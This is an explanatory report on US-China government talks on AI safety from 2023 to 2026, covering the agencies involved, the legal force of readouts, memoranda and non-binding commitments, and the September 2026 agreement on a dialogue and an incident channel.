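# Government talks on AI safety and the limits of military channels for preventing AI-related escalation

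## Background: the governments, the documents and the kinds of dialogue

Government talks on AI safety are meetings in which officials of different states discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what they might do about them together. The talks between the United States and China matter most, because the leading developers of AI work in those two countries. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents. American officials call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", while Chinese officials call it an AI dialogue.

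Washington and Beijing also have communication channels between their armed forces to keep a collision at sea or a misread manoeuvre from turning into a larger fight. Because armed forces now use AI, these channels overlap in subject with the government talks on AI safety, but different offices run the two.

### The dangers that governments discuss

The talks and related expert writing cover four kinds of danger: misuse of AI by non-state groups, models that act outside their instructions, cross-border accidents, and military use.

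After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and Trump's lead negotiator with China, gave priority to misuse, describing the coming talks as a way to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to the aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The worry is that a capable model could help a criminal gang or a terrorist cell break into computer networks or make a biological weapon when its members lack the skill. Xiao Qian, the deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, counts such groups' growing cyber and biological capabilities among the most pressing AI risks.

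Specialists use "loss of control" for cases where an AI system acts in ways that its operators did not ask for and cannot readily stop. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, warned in May 2026 that this could cause security problems in nuclear, biological, financial and other areas. China's national cybersecurity standards committee also addressed loss of control in official guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025, along with misuse in the cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The Asia Society noted this in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of which agencies in each country could carry on AI talks.

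Accidents can happen without malice or strange behaviour by a model, when an automated system fails and the failure spreads through a shared network or market to another country. Xiao adds a worse possibility, that the other country mistakes the malfunction for a deliberate attack. Military use ranges from software that helps choose targets to systems that support the command of nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

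One state can do a fair amount about all this alone. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested models from the American company Anthropic, in a top-secret setting, to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release, so that agencies can measure how well the models attack computer systems. But compliance is voluntary, and American agencies have no such access to models whose developers are in China. Chinese regulators likewise lack access to models developed in the United States. Software also crosses borders easily, so a group that cannot get what it wants from one country's models can try another's. Bessent complained in November 2026 that attackers were using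 "dangerous" Chinese models, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He concluded that American laboratories must stay ahead. A technical lead may help with defence, but it does not stop anyone from using the Chinese models.

The case for talking is simpler when the risk is a misread malfunction. However carefully the United States tests its own systems, a Chinese commander who sees one malfunction may not know it was a fault. Somebody has to tell him, and he needs some reason to believe it.

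The subject is still hard to discuss. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, and the Asia Society notes that in Washington this can sound like a request for sensitive American technology. Cyberattacks are also an awkward topic, given American complaints about Chinese operations against US infrastructure. The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the most workable starting point for technical exchanges, because neither government wants third parties to have those capabilities.

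### Readouts, fact sheets and other documents

Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from short official texts, which differ in who has agreed to them and whether they are binding. A readout is one government's published account of a meeting, which the other side has not signed. A fact sheet is one government's list of what it regards as the results of a meeting or a policy. A joint statement is a text that both governments have agreed on and issue as their common position. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written arrangement between governments or agencies that they usually do not intend to be legally binding. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law.

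Two governments' readouts of the same meeting can differ substantially. Fox News reported that after the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House left Taiwan out of its account, while Beijing made Taiwan central to its own. On 19 May, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but the Asia Society found some weeks later that Washington had still issued no parallel statement. Bessent had spoken publicly about the talks, though his remarks are a weaker record than a published text would be.

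By September the two accounts were much closer, and the White House and China's State Council described the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. Apart from "SI" and "AI", one difference is that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". The close wording suggests that officials had compared drafts, but these were still separate texts, and each government is responsible only for its own.

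Washington and Beijing sometimes issue joint statements. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the May 2025 tariff talks in Geneva presented "the first joint statement on trade in many years". At the September 2026 summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The United States and China have no treaty on AI, and the Asia Society does not expect the talks to produce a single arms-control treaty within their first year or two.

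### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part and whom they speak for. Track 1 dialogues are talks between officials who speak for their governments, such as the US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 dialogues mix private experts with officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. A closed workshop on testing AI models would count if a science ministry official attended alongside laboratory engineers and spoke only for himself. Track 2 dialogues are talks on state policy between non-officials, such as scholars, retired officers and company staff. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series in which Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua, signed statements on red lines for AI with Western counterparts.

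A dialogue's track depends on who takes part, not on the subject. Scientists and officials can discuss the same red lines, and the scientists may well understand them better, but only officials can make commitments for a ministry. People who work in the unofficial meetings know this. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 for a revival of the Track 1 dialogue on AI, which had not met for more than a year and a half.

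### Escalation and confidence-building

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, through more force, heavier weapons, new places or new participants. It is inadvertent when a side escalates without meaning to. Suppose one country's automated cyber tool spreads beyond its target and shuts down part of another country's military network. The first country may think it has done nothing serious, while the second thinks a war has begun and acts accordingly.

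A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, a hotline or a rule of conduct, that reduces misreading without limiting weapons. The AI incident channel is one, since it restricts neither models nor weapons. In a speech in New York in November 2026, Bessent said that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments that distrust each other can accept such measures because they are modest by design, but the measures depend on someone using them at the right moment.

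### Who speaks for Washington and Beijing

The Treasury leads on the American side because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had put Bessent in charge of. The Asia Society observes that the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player on AI and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

Several of those agencies are in the White House. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, provided one of the two American leaders at the 2024 Geneva talks. The Office of the National Cyber Director played a large part in drafting the executive order of June 2026, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy works mainly on promoting AI. The other American leader in Geneva was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, a post that ended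 with the change of administration. The department still has a bureau for arms control and deterrence whose duties include escalation risk. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, deals with the Chinese military.

The people who know most about testing the models work elsewhere, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center examines models under voluntary arrangements with the companies and has no power to delay a release. The Asia Society calls this mismatch the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both capitals.

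Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees finance and the trade negotiations with the United States, leads for Beijing. He met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September 2026 for economic talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* on tariffs from May 2025 lists the same three men as the two countries' representatives. China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met on AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva, more than two years before.

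China's foreign ministry ran the Geneva meeting through its department for North America and Oceania. The ministry represents China in international AI talks, but the Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity and the rank to direct the bodies that manage AI at home. The science ministry handles research policy and funding, and one of its vice ministers has at times represented China at international meetings on AI safety, including the 2025 meeting in Paris. The military operates separately from these bodies, through what the Asia Society calls "a parallel channel". The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has its own science and technology arm, which watches for commercial breakthroughs and connects them to military users.

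Economic officials conduct the AI talks, while the Department of War and the Central Military Commission conduct the military talks. The September 2026 summit also treated the AI incident channel and the MoU on military crisis communications as separate items. But the subjects overlap. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng commands military forces, yet in November Bessent, a finance minister, told the public that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

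The two presidents can connect the AI dialogue with the armed forces, since Trump is commander-in-chief and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission. They are meeting unusually often, with three meetings so far in 2026 and a fourth planned for mid-December in Miami. Between summits, though, any part of the AI dialogue that involves the armed forces has to go to offices that do not lead it.

### Chronology

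- August 2022: China suspends several military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan.
- November 2023: President Joe Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, and agree to start talks on AI and resume military ones.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
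- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to hold a new government dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: Xi makes a state visit to Washington, where the two sides establish the dialogue and agree on the AI incident channel.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and Bessent reports their understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

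## What an agreement to hold talks commits a state to

When Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 that their governments would hold regular talks on AI, they made a political commitment but perhaps not a legal one. Some agreements about dangerous technologies only require a government to attend a meeting, while others require it to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. It helps to ask what a government would have to do to break each promise, and who could prove that it had.

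### A scale of commitment

| Step | What would break the promise | Who could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | Staying away from the talks | Anyone, if the governments announced a date |
| Exchange information | Sending nothing, or holding back something the agreement covers | The other side can see silence, but seldom an omission |
| Notify | Keeping quiet about an event of the agreed kind | Only someone who learns of the event in another way |
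| Consult before acting | Acting first and talking afterwards | The other side, if it can see the act |
| Refrain | Doing the forbidden thing | Whoever can observe it, which may be nobody abroad |
| Accept verification | Turning inspectors away or deceiving them | The inspectors, if the deception is not too good |

A promise to report serious AI accidents restricts a state more than a promise to attend talks, and a promise to admit inspectors restricts it further. Breaches of the reporting promise are the hardest to prove, because other governments can see when a state misses a meeting or turns inspectors away, but they may not know that an accident has happened. For example, a model under test in one of a government's laboratories might break into a foreign company's network. If the government keeps quiet, the company may well blame criminals and never learn that the government should have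 given a warning.

Promises to refrain have the same weakness when the forbidden act is easy to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, a member, secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for years. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, by contrast, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and watched crews destroy the missiles. A promise not to train a certain kind of AI model would currently be closer to the 1972 convention, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the computers inside are doing.

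The wording of a commitment matters as much as the step it describes. A government that promises to "share information" without listing what it will share breaks that promise only if it shares nothing, and one that says it "intends to explore" sharing can hardly break that commitment at all. Legal force is separate from how much a commitment requires. A binding treaty may require only a yearly meeting, while a president can promise at a press conference to give up a whole class of weapons tests.

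### When a text binds in law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". So a memorandum, a joint statement or a set of minutes can be a treaty if the governments meant to take on legal obligations. Judges infer that intention mainly from the document's wording and the circumstances in which officials drew it up.

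A court may find that a document is binding even where a signatory says he did not intend to be bound. The best-known example is the International Court of Justice's 1994 judgment in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain*. The two countries had long disputed islands and a sea boundary. At a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990, their foreign ministers and the Saudi foreign minister signed minutes that reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to mediate, and allowed the dispute to go to the Court after that. Qatar went to the Court in July 1991, and Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of a conversation.

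The judges decided by 15 votes to 1 that the minutes were an international agreement, because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted. Bahrain's foreign minister told the judges that he had never thought he was signing anything binding, and that he could not have done so under his country's constitution. The judges saw no need to consider what he had intended, since he had signed the text. They also found it irrelevant that Qatar had waited six months before asking the United Nations to register the minutes.

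Governments that want to avoid being legally bound by accident can put a disclaimer in the document. American and British officials did so in September 2025 in the White House's memorandum of understanding with the British government on a "Technology Prosperity Deal" covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. They wrote that the memorandum created no legally binding obligations, called the two governments "Participants" and used "intend to" for nearly everything the two would do. Leaving out the disclaimer is a risk, though a small one if the rest of the text is vague, because US government lawyers treat precise wording as evidence that the parties intended to be bound. The State Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), give a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system"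 as an example of wording too vague to bind.

A government can also bind itself without any agreement. In the Nuclear Tests cases, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In 1974, while the cases were under way, the French president and his ministers announced that France would soon test only underground. The Court held that these public statements bound France because France had meant to commit itself, and that no other state needed to accept or answer them. It then dismissed the cases, since Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted. By the same reasoning, one government's readout of talks could create a legal obligation. But the Court added that judges should read such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action. Few readouts contain anything as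 definite as the French announcement.

### The duty to negotiate

A state can commit to negotiating without committing to any result. The International Court of Justice described what this involves in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, in which West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the seabed. The court said the governments had to make their talks "meaningful", which they are not if a government insists on its own position without contemplating any change. A delegation that attends only to read out a prepared statement has therefore not negotiated.

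Such a duty is hard to acquire by accident. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and it later argued that Chile had become legally bound, through a century of notes, declarations and communiqués, to negotiate over giving it a way back to the sea. The Court rejected the claim by 12 votes to 3. Several of its findings, set out in the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018), bear closely on the kind of texts that governments issue about AI:

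- In 1975 the two presidents signed a declaration in which they undertook to "continue the dialogue, at different levels". The Court saw no legal commitment in this to negotiate over the sea, which the presidents had not specifically mentioned.
- In 1986 the two foreign ministers issued communiqués about their talks. These were separate documents with different wording, and neither mentioned sovereign access to the sea.
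- Chile had declared more than once that it was willing to negotiate. The Court held that willingness is not an undertaking.
- In 2006 officials put "the maritime issue" on a 13-point agenda. Merely naming a subject, the Court held, did not oblige anyone to negotiate about it.

Bolivia also argued estoppel, the rule that a state may not go back on its word when another state has relied on it and been harmed as a result. The judges found that Bolivia had not shown any such harm. They also rejected the argument that all these exchanges together created a duty even if none did alone, and they found no general rule of international law that protects a state's "legitimate expectations".

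Judge Patrick Robinson dissented from the ruling, and his argument has some force. He thought that an expression of willingness can become an obligation if the context shows that the governments meant it to. He found such a context in a Chilean memorandum of 1961 and Bolivia's answer to it, which set out a definite aim for direct negotiations and the sort of compensation Chile would get. Even on his view, a general promise to keep talking about AI would probably not create an obligation, because it has no comparably definite aim.

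### When one side does not come

Suppose two governments announce a round of AI talks for a given month, and one of them does not come. Has it broken anything?

A government that agrees to hold talks and then stays away has broken a political promise. This is the easiest of the possible breaches to prove, provided the announcement was definite. Small differences between the two sides' wording can make it harder to prove. The American wording was "by November" and the Chinese "in November", for instance, so a meeting in October would strictly have satisfied only the American wording. A government that stays away can also say that it only wants another date, and the other side will then find it hard to show bad faith until some months have passed.

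The government that stayed away has probably not broken any legal obligation. If each side issued its own announcement, the two texts resemble the communiqués of 1986, and even a joint text would have to show that the governments meant to be legally bound. The government that attended can best argue its case from the Nuclear Tests cases. "We will meet in November" is firmer than "we are willing to meet", and a president may have said it in public. But France had told the world that it was giving up atmospheric tests, which were then the subject of a case before the Court. Governments often announce meetings and then postpone them, and hardly anyone thinks these announcements are legally binding.

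The answer could change if one government had relied on the other's promise of talks. If it had held back a new export rule because of that promise and been harmed as a result, it could at least plead estoppel. Travel costs alone would hardly be enough to support the claim.

A government that missed the talks would be in breach if it had signed an agreement with a date, a list of subjects and the word "shall". Even then, the other government would struggle to bring a case to court. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given such acceptance, so the Court could hear the case only if both agreed to it in some other way. Otherwise, the other government could respond politically, by complaining publicly or withholding something else that the absent government wanted.

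### What Washington must report to Congress

In the United States, a text that is not binding under international law can still create legal duties at home. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because it worried that presidents were making international agreements without telling it. For fifty years the act covered only binding agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a 2022 amendment also requires the Secretary of State to send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of "qualifying non-binding instruments" every month, and to publish many of them.

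An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025, for example, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to ask for the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report for May.

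Some results of AI talks with China could nevertheless go unreported to Congress. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the State Department will usually not send Congress texts that record the general outcomes of senior officials' meetings if the government publishes them within 30 days. This exception would cover much of what a summit produces. It does little harm if the published text is complete, but Congress has no automatic way to learn of a side understanding that two ministers reached orally. The act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit requirement for non-binding ones.

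The exemption for the armed forces is wider. It covers any non-binding instrument that officials conclude under the authorities of the Department of Defense, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, even if a committee chair sends a letter about it. The memorandum on military crisis communications that Trump and Xi agreed to sign would probably be exempt, unless the two sides made it binding. The exemption depends on whose authority officials use, so a military subject alone is not enough. The State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI, presumably because diplomats concluded it under their own authority.

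The department has also been slow. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, recommended that the department make its reports more timely and complete. The publisher of Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, has sued over late and missing texts, and on 31 August a federal court in Washington let most of the case go ahead. If the publisher wins, outsiders will have a way to force the government to publish the texts, but still no way to make it keep the promises in them.

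### AI agreements between other governments

Britain has signed the most bilateral AI texts, and its dealings with the United States are the best-documented case of what followed from one. On 1 April 2024 the two governments agreed a memorandum between their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, share information, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Nearly all of this belongs at the second step of the scale, the exchange of information. Only the joint test was specific enough for an outsider to check, and the institutes went beyond it in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

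The partnership then continued after a change of government in Washington, but its emphasis changed. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) presented the new deal as one that "strengthens and refocuses" their work together, with more weight on standards and measurement. Within three months, in December 2025, the United States suspended the deal because American officials were frustrated with Britain over trade barriers, including rules on food, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

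The UK-US technology memorandum was easy to suspend. Although it required six months' notice if one side wanted to end it and the two could not agree on a date, it would take effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. The ministerial working group was due within six months of the memorandum taking effect, but that date was undefined, so the promise to meet had no enforceable deadline. Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still only partial in October, with disputes over Britain's digital tax and online safety rules unresolved.

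In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute before an American review. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had by then declined twice in a month to submit a model, as Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This was a serious loss for the British testers, but Washington does not appear to have broken a promise. The joint test in the 2024 memorandum concerned a public model, the institutes had agreed to share information only as far as laws and contracts allowed, and nobody had promised to consult London first.

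Britain's newer agreements with allies are at the same stage. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia, under which the two countries aim to share information about AI risks and do research together (Australian Government, 2026). In October it renewed a partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists information on the risks and capabilities of advanced models, along with plans to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

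Some military AI agreements do not fit on the scale because their purpose is to build something together. Britain and Ukraine signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities in Kyiv in August 2026 (Stanciuc, *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*, 2026). A British-American defence partnership announced the next month is meant to produce AI systems that the two forces can use together (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). These agreements may deepen an alliance, but they do not limit how either partner uses AI.

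China and France are a more useful comparison for Washington and Beijing, since they are not allies. During Xi's state visit to Paris in May 2024, they issued a joint declaration on AI and its global governance. That is more than Washington and Beijing produced on AI in September 2026, but the declaration consisted largely of common principles, and its practical provisions were mostly about taking part in each other's AI conferences, which puts it at the bottom step. China did send a vice premier to the summit that France hosted in February 2025.

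None of these agreements commits a government to notify its partner of AI accidents, consult before releasing a dangerous model, or accept inspection. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is meant to go one step further than the allies' agreements by providing for notification. Allies have less need for a formal duty to warn because they have many other ways of talking, so the difference does not show that the rivals trust each other more.

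### What non-binding promises are worth

A sceptic can say that this diplomacy produces only documents. The United States dropped its technology deal with one of its closest allies over food rules without breaking any legal obligation. Even a record of kept promises may show only that the promises were easy to keep, since governments tend to promise what they already mean to do. The joint tests of 2024 may be an example, because both institutes existed to test models and wanted to work together.

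Governments have reasons to prefer such texts. In 2025 the United States told the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, that they offer flexibility and need few formal procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service. This helps with a subject that changes as fast as AI, because a treaty might take years to negotiate and then need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But the same flexibility made it easy for the United States to suspend its deal with Britain.

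The best evidence against the sceptic comes from the Cold War. The State Department's regulation cites the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries signed, as its example of a text with political but no legal force. The signatories agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops and to meet again to review progress. Those later meetings gave diplomats a standing agenda. In Stockholm in 1986 the same governments lowered the troop threshold, lengthened the notice period and accepted inspections on demand to verify compliance, still without a treaty. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year.

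Helsinki was a favourable case, though. The Soviet Union badly wanted the Final Act's recognition of Europe's post-war borders, so it had something to lose by walking out, and by 1986 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted agreements with the West. An AI dialogue has no comparable built-in incentive. States can also stop taking part in binding treaties. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, in February 2023, although the treaty did not provide for suspension.

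On AI, there is better evidence that talks create working relationships than that those relationships make it harder for a government to say no. The American and British institutes had colleagues to call and a shared way of testing models, and negotiators wrote their partnership into the next agreement when the politics changed. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times, reports that the Trump administration reversed the White House's request to the AI companies in October 2026, about two weeks after news of it. British officials may have been able to point to two years of joint work. But the administration was also becoming more open to safety rules at home, and that alone could explain the change.

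## The United States-China AI dialogue, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have held two publicly known rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The two countries' presidents handled much of the other discussion at summits, where tariffs, Taiwan and fentanyl left less time for AI. In three years the two governments have gone from promising to talk about AI to promising a standing dialogue. They have also agreed on an incident channel but have not published any rules for it.

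### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi first promised government talks on AI on 15 November 2023, in Woodside, California. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. Beijing's readout listed government talks on AI among several fields for cooperation, alongside counternarcotics and military contacts. Neither side published a date, an agenda or the name of an official in charge. The commitment was therefore at the lowest level of the scale, a promise to meet, and without a date nobody could have shown that either government had broken it.

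The two governments nevertheless held the promised talks within six months. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold the first round that spring, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also lists China's science ministry, state planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry as supporting participants.

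In the view of Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. American officials told reporters before the meeting that US technology controls were not up for negotiation. A week before it, the Commerce Department had revoked licences under which Intel and Qualcomm sold chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, so the Chinese delegation almost certainly raised the subject of chips.

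Afterwards Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI sector and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither account mentioned the other side's complaint. The two governments issued no joint text and set no date for a second round. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the outcomes modest.

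The choice of delegates may have been part of the problem. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want both countries to send delegations that pair senior officials with real technical experts, and they cite Geneva as a meeting that stalled without that pairing. Better delegations might well have made more progress on how to test a model, but they would not have done so on export controls, because the Americans had instructions not to bargain over those.

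### The gap after Geneva

The next round came twenty-eight months later. Biden was president for the first eight, when relations were not hostile by the standards of the relationship. In July 2024 the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI at the United Nations, after China had co-sponsored an American one in March. The two governments were still considering a second round when Sullivan visited Beijing in August. In Lima in November, Biden and Xi issued their statement on nuclear weapons. But no second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

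Trump's incoming team showed little interest in continuing the dialogue. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a person who had urged the team to do so during the transition. This person recalled that the officials' view was "far more laissez-faire" and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and Beijing's readout listed AI among possible areas of cooperation, along with money laundering and infectious disease. No AI talks followed from that meeting either.

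A new AI model changed the administration's mind. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. The model alarmed officials in both capitals, according to the same news report, and they quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing the following month. One senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it had in many other areas. The rivalry over technology had not eased, so shared alarm about the model seems to have prompted these discussions after two years of recommendations had failed to.

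### Beijing, May 2026

The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported that China's announcement of a new dialogue, made after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, confirmed what Bessent had already told the press. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman added that the two countries should work together to promote AI and improve its governance. He did not give a date for the talks or say who would lead them.

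The White House's fact sheet on the summit does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, poultry from American states free of bird flu, the new Boards of Trade and Investment, rare earths, Iran and North Korea.

Washington had probably agreed to the plan despite the omission, since Bessent had described the same plan and later held the talks. The administration may have left it out because the fact sheet was about deals "Delivering for American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", according to its title, and talks with China on AI risks did not fit that theme. The administration may also have been wary of advertising the plan.

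### New York and Washington, September 2026

Before the first round, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the US side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Expectations were low, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Reuters that the two sides might settle some basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (one of the most capable models of its time).

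Bessent and He Lifeng held the round in New York on 20 September. The Chinese readout carried by China Daily is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. Bessent gave more detail on CNBC. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, with an emergency line for incidents, and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He wanted them to start on protocols to build a shared understanding of the main risks. His examples were AI agents that escape control and non-state groups, especially in cyberspace. Neither government has published any definitions, including one of a frontier model.

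Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote online that super intelligence would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote, meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later, standing next to him at the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the two statements. Xi's remark does not flatly contradict Trump's, because a government can favour human control and still reject new rules, but it gives little support to Trump's claim that China wanted no change.

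The visit ended with the standing dialogue and the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

### The September texts side by side

The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is the seventh of its eight items. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

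| Point | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
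| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
| Shared name for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

Translation alone does not explain why the two governments use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Beijing then published an English text that used "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Chinese officials may have humoured him in the meeting, or agreed only that he could use the term. In the readout of the Shenzhen summit two months later, Chinese state media used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and the ordinary word for AI when reporting Xi's.

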